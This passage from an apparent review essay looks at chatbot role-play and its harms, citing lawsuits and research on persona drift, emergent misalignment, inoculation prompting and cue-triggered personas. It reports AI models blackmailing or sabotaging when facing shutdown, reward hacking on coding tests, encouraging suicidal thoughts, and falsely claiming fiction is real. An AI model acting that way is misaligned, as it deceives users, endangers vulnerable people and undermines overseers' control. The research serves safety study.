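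A frame that both sides accept may also fade. A user may see the notice so often that she stops reading it, while the story gains new details every day. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly this happens. Miranda Bogen, who directs an AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told TIME that safeguards seem to become more fragile as conversations grow longer. She noted that Google made Gemini's memory automatic and persistent in August 2025, the month Gavalas began using Gemini. Bogen was talking about the chatbot's safeguards, but a story that resumes where it stopped yesterday also gives the user fewer natural moments to step out of it.

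Real places and people, like the street in the stalker story, weaken the fictional frame in another way. When Gavalas sent a photograph of a car's number plate, Gemini allegedly replied that it had checked the plate and that the car belonged to the people following him. A printed thriller can't incorporate a car outside the reader's window. Such details can make a story seem confirmed and give a person a real place to go. Among other measures, the family wants the court to make Google block invented narratives tied to real locations and targets, IBTimes UK reports. That would address the problem directly, but a strict version would also stop people from writing ordinary crime stories set in Miami.

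Finally, the chatbot may deny that it is telling a story. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, warns that characters on Character.AI may claim to be real despite the disclaimers. Such a claim can be a legitimate part of a ghost story, but it deceives a user who has stopped playing and sincerely asks whether any of it is true. Users may ask in the same words whether they are playing or sincere, so a chatbot that stays in character can easily give the wrong kind of answer. People who play live-action games often agree on a word that stops the game, and a chatbot product could have one too. The word would help only users who still suspect that they are in a game, as Gavalas apparently did in August.

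### Children and people prone to psychosis

Children are the group that regulators and companies worry about most. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), conducted with two doctors from a Stanford mental health laboratory, rated Character.AI's overall risk as "unacceptable" and advised against any use by people under 18. A product review like this can show that an app produces harmful replies or that a character claims to be real, but it doesn't measure whether children lose track of fiction more easily than adults. Feshbach's small experiment with riot footage even suggests that children can make good use of a fiction label, at least for a film.

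The best-known case involving a child is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in Florida, and alleged that its chatbots were responsible. In October 2025, Fortune's *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (2025) reported that the company would end teenagers' chats amid mounting lawsuits. The ban on open-ended chat took effect on 25 November, according to eSafety, though teenagers could still use the app to make videos and stories. The company evidently decided not to rely on a notice for this age group, which may reflect legal risk as much as evidence about how teenagers understand fiction.

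Some alleged harm to children involves no fiction. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit filed in November 2026 on behalf of a 13-year-old who encountered Gemini through Google's search page on a school laptop. The suit alleges that Gemini told her she had several severe psychological disorders, and includes a claim under California's companion law. A child who receives a diagnosis from a search page has no reason to think it is part of a story, so a disclaimer about fiction would be irrelevant.

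People prone to psychosis may be at risk because psychosis can make it hard to tell what is real, and a chatbot that goes along with a false belief can add new details to it every day. Knox and colleagues' worry about companions with no natural endpoint applies here too, since a delusion built with a chatbot has no set ending.

There is little direct evidence on whether people with a history of psychosis are more likely to lose track of a fiction. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review of human-like technology, warns that people with mental illness may not understand what a chatbot cannot do, such as provide care in a crisis. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found nine articles that mention a risk of emotional dependence and two that mention users overestimating a chatbot's ability to provide therapy. These counts show what researchers worry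 about, but not how often these problems occur. Court cases can't show that either, because they begin with people who came to harm. To show a greater risk, researchers would have to give people with and without a history of psychosis the same mild story under the same fictional frame, then compare how well each group kept track of the frame.

People diagnosed with psychosis may still be able to use fiction. Many patients in the AVATAR trials improved, though they had agreed to the exercise beforehand and a therapist supervised every conversation.

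## What changes inside a language model when it plays a character

A chatbot that plays a stalker writes lines it would not normally write, but it is less obvious whether anything else about the model changes. It might start to treat the character's beliefs as true, take the risks the character would take, or answer differently after the scene is over. An actor playing Ptolemy says on stage that the sun goes round the Earth, but we wouldn't expect him to teach his children that. Researchers have begun to test whether language models also keep a role separate from what they believe and do outside it.

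### The assistant as a character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued that people should understand a chatbot's behaviour as role-play instead of crediting it with human mental states. On this view, a chatbot that apologises for a mistake is playing a helpful assistant, just as it would play a pirate if asked to.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, propose a more specific version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate characters in its first round of training because predicting text about people requires some account of what those people want and know. In their example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference,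 which fits both his ambition and her ignorance. Later training selects and refines the default persona, which they call the Assistant.

Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from slips in which Claude models wrote as if they were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Marks and colleagues think such details come from the human characters in the training text. Stronger evidence comes from patterns of internal activity that appear when a model reads about a secretive or sarcastic person. When researchers amplified one of these patterns, the Assistant showed the same trait.

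But the theory is hard to refute. Some models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, a mistake few human characters would make. Marks and colleagues reply that an author with limited abilities can also write a character badly. Their reply is reasonable, but it lets the theory fit many failures. They are also unsure how complete the theory is. The possibilities range from a model that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask to one that has no aims and runs characters as an operating system runs programs.

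If they are broadly right, asking a chatbot for fiction replaces its default character with another one, rather than switching it from sincerity to pretence. A person who leaves a game returns to her own life, but a model's closest equivalent is its default persona, so researchers mostly compare other characters with that.

### Testing whether a model believes its character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether a model that speaks as someone from the past, such as Darwin, also comes to represent the errors of that person's time as true. They chose 15 personas: ten historical figures and five generic people from the same eras. For each persona, they had an AI model write 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also collected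 120 false statements on matching topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, a difference in how the model represents them reflects the character and not a general tendency to accept falsehoods.

Sturgeon and colleagues looked inside the model with a truth probe, a simple classifier used to tell whether the model represents a statement as true. The probe uses the long lists of numbers that the model's layers (successive stages of the calculation) produce as it reads the statement. The researchers trained the probe on 800 true and 800 false statements and set the scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. If playing Darwin moved the aether statement from near 0 to near 1, the model would be representing it much as it represents ordinary facts.

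They also tested behaviour. They inserted a false claim into the conversation as if the model had just made it, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another AI model judged whether the first one stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim. For instance, a model that had really accepted that the aether exists should say that light could not cross a space without it.

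The researchers produced the personas in four ways:

- A prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- In-context examples gave up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character.
- Character training started from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It taught the model to prefer answers that fitted the description to its own usual ones, and then trained it on self-descriptions written as the character.

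The comparison models had emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B, the larger of the two main models tested.

| Method | Protection gap | Rise in truth score | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.86 | | under 15% | |
| In-context examples | 0.46 | | under 15% | |
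| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.93 | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.56 | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The protection gap compares the character's own errors with errors the character would have rejected. A positive gap means the role lowered the truth scores of the character's own errors less than those of the errors it would have rejected. The gap uses a different scale from the rise in truth score, so a gap of 0.93 does not mean the model came close to accepting the errors. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the truth scores of the two kinds of error stayed close together.

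When prompted to play a character, the model identified itself as that character every time, and after fine-tuning it did so 98% of the time. But when challenged on the character's errors, the fine-tuned model withdrew or failed to defend them about six times in seven. It often stayed in character while doing this, for example by retracting one of Darwin's claims while still speaking as Darwin.

When challenged, the fine-tuned model stood by 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, but only 0.5% of the falsehoods the character would have rejected. If these rates are the two ends of a scale, the 14.2% rate for the character's errors is about a fifth of the way up ((14.2 − 0.5)/(64.9 − 0.5) = 0.21). This resembles a retained effect, but isn't strictly one because the statements differ. Sturgeon and colleagues call role-play shallow because prompts, in-context examples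 and fine-tuning on answers in character produced convincing personas without substantially changing how the model represents truth internally. The model's weak commitment to the character's errors under challenge also supports this view.

Character training changed the models more than prompting did. The trained models defended most of the character's errors and denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The effect was weaker in the smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, which defended 42% of the errors and reasoned from 54%. Long enough training in a role can therefore change what a model defends and infers, even if a prompt does not.

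The table makes the comparison with emergent misalignment look more clear-cut than it is. The 0.28 comes from the two categories of statement whose truth scores moved most, those that deny historical atrocities and those that endorse the people behind them. Truth scores for neutral statements barely moved. The persona figures, however, average over everything the researchers thought the character would have got wrong. But the gap remained when Sturgeon and colleagues gave character models the same amount of training, so the amount of training is probably not the whole explanation.

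### What a truth probe cannot show

A probe finds a pattern that correlates with truth in the statements used to train it. The pattern may partly reflect how plausible a sentence sounds or how likely it is to appear in print, and errors that educated people once believed tend to sound plausible. After fine-tuning, the characters' errors scored 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning had added only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 without it, which is high for statements the model supposedly represents as false.

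The personas were more likely to stand by errors with higher scores, keeping to about 7% of those one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. But the correlation is only 0.21, so a score is a poor predictor of what the model will do with any particular claim.

Training can also change the pattern, so researchers have to build a new probe for each trained model. Measured with such a probe on the scale from 0 to 1, the protection gap for fine-tuned personas was −0.03, or practically zero. The apparent protection of the character's errors may therefore depend on how researchers measure it. The 0.12 for character training is also uncertain, because Sturgeon and colleagues elsewhere give the same figure as the gap between the two kinds of error in an early layer, where their original probe could not separate true from false in chat conversations. In the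 later layer, which they trust more, the gap was 0.20.

They use "belief" as shorthand for these scores and behaviours, without claiming that a model believes things as a person does. They also did not vary the fictional frame. Their prompts told the model whom to play, but no group of models received the same errors once as a novel and once as fact. The results therefore show that a prompted role changes a model's beliefs little, but not how much presenting the errors as fiction contributes to that.

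### How many of a character's choices come from the model

A model can adopt a character's beliefs only superficially and still act on the character's motives. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ANIMASK* with 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts. They stopped each one a little past the middle and had one of six models play all the main characters from there, with no instructions about the plot. Whenever a character faced a choice with consequences, they also asked the model to choose without the character's personality and goals, keeping only the name, location and factual memories. An AI judge rated how hard the character pushed in each action on a five-step scale, from giving way to crossing a line by force, threat, theft or deception.

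The researchers recorded 3,846 choices and analysed the 2,824 made by characters whose interview answers were consistent with their personas. In about three quarters of cases, the model's choice without a persona was already one the persona allowed. The persona demonstrably changed between 7% and 18% of choices, depending on the model.

| What the persona called for | Model did it with the persona | Model did it without the persona |
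|---|---|---|
| Giving way | 67% | 59% |
| Holding back | 69% | 66% |
| Pressing on | 86% | 80% |
| Open opposition | 85% | 70% |
| Crossing a line | 80% | 66% |

The persona mattered most for the boldest actions. But when a persona called for crossing a line, the model would have crossed it without the persona two-thirds of the time, presumably because the story was already heading that way. This complicates Zhang and colleagues' finding that the model is the cautious partner. Without the persona, the model chose a weaker action than the persona called for in about one choice in six, and a stronger one in about one in ten.

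The models' caution is easier to see in whole stories. Human authors resolved the central conflict in 39 of the 40 originals, whereas only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a character achieving a goal. In one script, a secretary can save her cousin by accepting a deal. She accepts in the original and is engaged two years later, but all six models left her undecided to the end. Another character said in every interview that she placed her own supremacy above any moral restraint, but when the time came to use force she backed away, as the model did without her persona.

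The method probably understates the persona's effect. A model with the persona produced the scenes leading up to each choice, so the version without it could infer the character from those scenes. Two different actions can also get the same score on the scale. Still, a model can describe a character accurately and act much as it would have without the persona. Across characters, interview scores for personality were almost unrelated to how often the persona changed a choice.

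### Conversations that pull a model out of its default

A model's default persona can also weaken when nobody has asked for a character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, such as consultant, ghost and bard. They averaged the internal activity for each role and looked for the main way the roles differed, which they call the Assistant Axis. In all three models, roles like evaluator and consultant lay at one end, near the default assistant, and fantastical roles lay at the other. When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant end, the model became more likely to claim a human name and birthplace.

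They then had other AI models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near their default when helping with coding and writing. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about the nature of AI moved them far along the axis. Messages that revealed emotional vulnerability, pressed the model to describe its own experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice had this effect. In one conversation, Llama drifted while talking to a simulated user in distress and ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

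The further a role took a model from its default, the more often the model answered a later harmful question harmfully, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. The kind of role also mattered, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default but only the demon role led to many harmful answers. More generally, a role-play frame can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

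Lu and colleagues tested a remedy that sets a floor on how far the activity can move from the assistant end:

**new activity = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)**

Here *h* is the model's activity at one layer, *v* is the axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and *τ* is the floor. If the position is above the floor, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves the activity back up to the floor. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60% without reducing scores on four tests of ability. The researchers picked the best of many settings, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. A strict floor might also make a model worse at playing a convincing villain, which those tests would not measure.

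The study used simulated users, and its largest model is well behind today's best. The drift is still relevant outside fiction, because a person who asks a chatbot for emotional support may end up talking to something less like the assistant she started with, even though neither side proposed a role.

### The same text as an example or as someone else's document

The clearest evidence that framing can change how a text affects a model comes from an experiment that did not involve fiction. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Gemini model received eight pieces of reckless advice about money or extreme sports. The same advice appeared either as examples of how an assistant had answered earlier questions or as excerpts from documents to consult. The model then answered 64 other questions, many on unrelated subjects.

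The model's answers to other questions were much worse when it was given the advice as examples than as documents. When someone described feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model given examples recommended cutting off their social support and forcing them to sink or swim. Given the same advice as documents, it suggested learning the language gradually and building a community. Across all the questions, the rate of badly misaligned answers was 30.0 percentage points higher with the financial examples than with the financial documents, and 31.6 points higher for sports. The gap appeared in all ten sets of advice tested.

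On the 35 questions furthest from money and danger, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time when the financial text was presented as examples and 1.1% when it was presented as documents. For sports, the rates were 31.4% and 1.4%. The document frame therefore left less than 5% of the effect, whereas a fiction label usually leaves far more of the effect on a person's emotions or beliefs. However, the frame changed the model's task as well as the status of the text, because a model tends to continue the pattern in examples but look up information in documents. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to continue in the style of the financial documents, 68% of its answers were misaligned. Harmless documents with a similar instruction produced no misaligned answers, so the effect required both harmful content and a cue to continue it.

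Not all models reacted this way. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap of 10.9 points for finance, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. If the examples don't affect a model, another frame can't reduce their effect.

A role-play request attributes the words to someone else, as a document does, but it also asks the model to write the character's next line, as the examples do. If the request to continue is what matters, calling a scene fiction may protect a susceptible model less than asking it to summarise the scene. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

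### Carry-over within a conversation

Researchers have also asked whether a distressing story affects a model's later answers in the same conversation. Much of this work uses questionnaires designed for people. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) gave one such questionnaire to several models and found that six of them answered consistently.

In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a questionnaire that scores anxiety from 20 to 80. It scored 30.8 without any story and 67.8 after first-person accounts of events such as a car accident or an ambush. When a relaxation exercise followed the account, it scored 44.4, which removed about 63% of the increase. Ben-Zion and colleagues stress that "anxiety" here is a metaphor for the model's answers.

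The researchers asked each of the 20 questions separately and put the whole account before each one, so the model always answered with the ambush in its context. It may have been continuing the text in the narrator's voice, so these numbers do not show that a mood outlasted the story. The researchers also did not present the same account as fiction to one copy of the model and as fact to another, so the retained effect cannot be calculated.

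The role a model plays can affect its answers at least as much as what it has read. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients. The models described their training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as betrayal. Their anxiety scores were in the human range for moderate or severe anxiety in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% of sessions with one who used the style of cognitive therapy, but in no sessions with a therapist who stayed neutral or kept firm boundaries. Claude repeatedly declined to play the client.

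This pattern looks more like a performance that follows the therapist's cues than a lasting state. Removing the earlier conversation made little difference to how often the models returned to these themes (0.13 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.41), so the stories did not depend on distress building up from one question to the next. Khadangi and colleagues found that the themes also appeared in a performance review, in more technical language, so the therapy frame affected how the models expressed the themes more than whether they expressed them.

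Measuring a model's internal activity avoids relying on its self-reports. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories, each about a character who felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activity for each emotion to get patterns for concepts such as "calm" and "desperate". The same patterns appeared when Claude was acting as an assistant, and they influenced its behaviour. Amplifying the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and amplifying the "hostile" pattern made it less likely.

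A model therefore seems to use the same emotion concepts for invented characters as for its default persona. This doesn't show that either has feelings, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it does. Critics doubt that the patterns work much like human emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that the patterns influence the model's output but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals and people.

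The patterns mostly reflected whichever emotion was relevant to the words the model was reading or about to write. The researchers looked for a signal that tracked a character's mood throughout a conversation and did not find a convincing one. Earlier text still had an influence. In one test, a user said their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described an anniversary party in identical words. Activity in the model's later layers differed between the two versions while it read about the party, and the difference was large just before it replied. Because earlier text stays in its context, a model can carry emotion forward without anything like a continuous mood.

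Other results suggest that a change of subject can weaken this influence. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the user's latest message. Liu and colleagues placed the reckless advice in the model's own earlier replies in a real conversation. When the next question did not ask the model to continue in that style, at most 4.8% of Gemini's and Grok's answers were misaligned. Neither experiment tested a long story that the user had declared finished.

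A direct test would give one copy of a model a frightening scene to play as fiction, a second copy the same text as a true report, and a third copy a neutral text. The researcher would then tell all three that the subject was closed and ask for help with a tax form. Comparing their advice would show how much the scene still affected the model, and whether calling it fiction had made any difference.

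## What a model keeps after training on fiction or role-play

Training on fiction can affect a model's later conversations, unlike a role-play that a user prompts. What the model keeps depends partly on how the training text was framed.

### How a frame changes what a model learns

There are usually many different changes to a model's weights that would make it more likely to give the answer in a training example. Suppose the example is a reply that tells a lonely pensioner to put his savings into a stranger's company. The model could become more likely to produce that one reply, to give bad financial advice in general, or to harm the people it talks to. A general disposition to do harm would make thousands of such examples more likely, so training can shift the model towards it even though no example mentions it. If the user had asked for a swindler's lines in a play, an ordinary helpful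 assistant could have written the same words, so training on them would be less likely to change the assistant's disposition.

The frame also affects the size of the adjustment. Training adjusts the model to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the example's answer. In the simplest case, a choice between fixed options, this raises the score of the example's option in proportion to 1 − *p*. If, for example, the model would give the swindler's advice 1% of the time in reply to a plain question and 60% of the time when asked for the play, the increase is proportional to 0.99 without the frame and 0.40 with it.

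### Insecure code written for a class

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends the best-known experiment on this question. In the original experiment, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for help with Python programs. Every answer contained code with a security hole, which the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, although none of this was in its training examples. This was the first reported case of emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to test questions were misaligned, and 65% were when the questions resembled coding tasks.

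The researchers also trained two control models. One learned from secure code, and the other from exactly the same insecure answers, but with users who asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Neither became broadly misaligned. Compared with the secure-code model, the insecure code's retained effect under the classroom frame was therefore close to zero. Betley and colleagues suggested that a request for teaching material explains the assistant's answers without assuming malice. Like the rules of poker, the request changes what an act counts as, though it isn't fiction.

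The protection was incomplete in a newer model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the classroom data seven times and asked it eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Almost none of its answers were misaligned, but 7.1% were when the same questions appeared inside a note about preparing materials for a class. One answer about gender roles said that women belong in the kitchen. The note did not have this effect on models trained on secure code, so it was not enough on its own to cause the misalignment. It also had little effect on GPT-4o with the same classroom training (0.3%). In GPT-4.1, the classroom frame had apparently kept misaligned answers out of ordinary conversations but caused some to appear when classes were mentioned.

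### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting turns the classroom control into a training method. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, trains on the bad examples, and leaves the instruction out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried this with four sets of examples that each taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one set, the programs were written only to pass their tests, without solving the general problem. In another, the correct answer to every maths problem matched the user's guess, so a model could learn either to solve the problems or to agree with the user. Models trained with an instruction such as "hard-code the solution to pass the tests" picked up less of the bad habit and lost little of the skill.

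Wichers and colleagues similarly argue that the method works because a model that already cheats on request has little left to learn from an example of cheating. In support, they found that the prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training generally protected best, while irrelevant prompts had a much smaller effect. However, developers need to know in advance which behaviour to ask for, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and some inoculated models became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

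Inoculation prompting has attracted most interest as a remedy for reward hacking, which means cheating a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models can learn to do this in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced this wider misalignment by 75% to 90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), citing Anthropic's risk reports, notes that the company has since used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

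In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the benefit with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and it learned to cheat almost every time. It also scored worse on misalignment tests, which included chances to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Copies trained with a prompt stating that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" also cheated, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

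Jose and Stastny then tried to supply the same message in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. Yet once it had learned to reward hack, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across separate training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. A model can therefore endorse a frame when asked about it without that frame preventing misalignment in later training. Similarly, people who understood what a fiction label meant still took beliefs from the story.

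Other results are less favourable to inoculation. Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit, and *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* cites work by Wong and colleagues in which inoculation gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

### Bad behaviour that returns with a cue

A model might also learn the bad behaviour in full but tie it to the training prompt, so that it seems well behaved without the prompt. Riché and Warncke argued in 2026 that part of inoculation's benefit comes from this, and that any fixed training prompt would provide that part. Irrelevant prompts had a much weaker effect in Wichers and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that the link to the prompt isn't the whole explanation.

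The two explanations are hard to tell apart from a model's ordinary behaviour. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it (*Countdown-Code*, 2026). *Countdown-Code* concludes that they had not deeply internalised cheating, but a fully learned habit that one sentence switches on would produce the same results.

Dubiński and colleagues looked for other cues that bring the behaviour back, and used a role-play frame in one experiment. They trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 harmless examples and 90 questions with answers that fitted Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions also asked for an unusual answer format, which the researchers used again in their tests. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with the instruction "When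 roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

Training with a role-play instruction suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of ten training runs, as long as the instruction was absent when the model was later used. When it was present, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly every time, far more often than models trained without it. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also revived the persona, in up to 90% of answers from some models and none from others. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" could revive it. A different training instruction, which asked for the answer a well-known person from the twentieth century might have given, worked much better, because only very similar wording brought the persona back. Training with a role-play frame can thus confine a character to role-play, but a user who later proposes a harmless game may still trigger it.

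Dubiński and colleagues got similar results when they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers even under innocent prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which did not cause such answers in the original model.

Some kinds of training reduce the problem. In another experiment, models learned from wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to answer wrongly on purpose, "as if playing a game". When the researchers repeated that instruction in the tests, DeepSeek V3.1 gave misaligned answers to other questions 18.4% of the time. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers came with written reasoning, which could mention that the user wanted a wrong answer. It was 6.3% when answers from the same source came without the reasoning, so the reasoning accounted for only part of the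 drop. In a related experiment, GPT-4.1 was less affected after training on its own wrong answers (11.6%) than on another model's (21.6%).

The protection in MacDiarmid and colleagues' models may be more robust than in the models Dubiński and colleagues trained, because MacDiarmid and colleagues' models wrote out their reasoning and reinforcement learning also uses a model's own answers. But Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning itself.

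Such cues also occur without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers were misaligned. The rate was 25% when they asked it to write its answers inside a Python template. A developer who tests only with everyday questions could miss this misalignment.

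One proposal is to create a cue deliberately. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training a model on documents in which AI systems may misbehave inside a specially marked context, similar to a fictional frame, but behave normally outside it. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* reports that nearby cues can reactivate the misbehaviour, so the marking does not reliably contain it.

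### Whether bad training instils a character

Researchers still disagree about why training a model on insecure code can lead it to praise Nazis. One explanation is that the model learns to play a character who behaves badly on every subject. This fits Marks and colleagues' theory that training selects among characters the model has already learned to simulate.

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained copies of two fairly small models on answers to questions about health, careers and car maintenance. Some copies learned from answers that were merely wrong, and others from answers in the voice of an evil character. The evil answers made the models clearly misaligned on other questions, while the wrong answers had almost no such effect. Only the wrong answers lowered scores on a test of general knowledge, so general damage doesn't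 explain the misalignment. But the evil answers were also openly malicious, so the more harmful text, rather than the character, may explain the difference. Su and colleagues do not claim that character is the only cause.

Measurements of models' internal activity also support this. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. The training strengthened patterns of activity associated with sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened patterns associated with refusing requests and being an assistant. In one model, amplifying a single pattern that responds to requests for an "evil" mode made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after the harmful training. Amplifying randomly chosen patterns had almost no effect.

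In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on harmful data gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training prompts. They measured this distance in the model's internal activity before the harmful training. Its rank correlation with evil answers averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They reject the idea that the model becomes a generally evil character, because such a character should be evil on distant subjects too. When they simply told four models without the harmful training to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08, compared with about −0.75 for the same models after training on insecure code.

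The models behind that average differed widely. In Olmo 3.1, the prompted villain showed almost the same pattern as the trained model (−0.66 and −0.65), whereas in Gemma 3 it showed the opposite pattern (+0.69). Li and colleagues also compared trained models only with prompted characters. A trained character may behave differently, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that character training affected models more deeply than prompting did. A fairer test would train one copy of a model on an evil character and another on insecure code, then compare how their misbehaviour fades with distance.

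The two views are compatible if training strengthens a villainous character that the model had already learned, but mainly for prompts like those in the training set. Dubiński and colleagues call such characters "conditional personas". The findings on distance would also help to explain the classroom control, because asking for class materials makes the training examples less like everyday questions and more like other prompts about classes, which is where GPT-4.1's misbehaviour reappeared.

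### Text labelled false and text about villains

The inoculation experiments applied the frame to the assistant's own answers. When a model trains on a novel or a film synopsis, the text is a document, and a label describes all of it.

*Believe It or Not* (2025) tested such labels on documents full of false facts. One label stated that the document was synthetic and that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. When asked, the models easily recognised these documents as untrustworthy. Training on them still made the models more likely to treat the claims as true, and clear signs of falsehood weakened the implanted beliefs only when the claims were egregious. The researchers infer from a further variation that a model does not internalise a claim if it only pretends during training that the claim is true. If they are right, having a model pretend protects it better than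 labelling the document does. The labels seem about as weak as the warnings that failed to stop readers picking up planted errors from stories.

Fine-tuning a finished model on human writing about villains seems to do little harm. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the patterns behind misalignment. These included many about fictional villains, domination and coercion, as well as sarcastic blogs. They cleaned up selected documents, paired each with a matching question, and fine-tuned three models on 500 or 1,000 of these question-and-document pairs. At most 4.6% of a model's answers became misaligned, and in that case about a third of its answers were incoherent.

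Training on new questions and answers that a language model wrote, inspired by the same documents, brought the misaligned share to 10.4%, with far fewer incoherent answers. Machine-written pairs based on random documents produced 4.0% in the same model, so the dark content mattered as well as the form. Perhaps a web page about a tyrant doesn't read like an assistant speaking, even when it is put in place of the assistant's answer. Vetter and colleagues can't rule out that something in the style of machine-written text was responsible instead.

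### Stories about well-behaved AIs

If models learn from fiction how AIs act, fiction with better-behaved AI characters should improve their behaviour. Anthropic tested this after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test where they faced a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the safety training of the time, mostly ordinary chats, did not prepare the models for such situations, so they fell back on their first round of training. On this account, the models treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as AIs in science fiction often do. A related test supports this explanation, because Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

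In their first experiment, Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about superintelligent AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The stories were clearly fictional and did not focus on blackmail or the other misdeeds in the tests. The researchers took a model that had completed only its first round of training and trained it on 14 million tokens (word fragments) of these stories, then on general chats. They trained a comparison model without the stories. The model trained on the stories misbehaved considerably less often in tests that gave it chances to, for example, blackmail someone or sabotage research.

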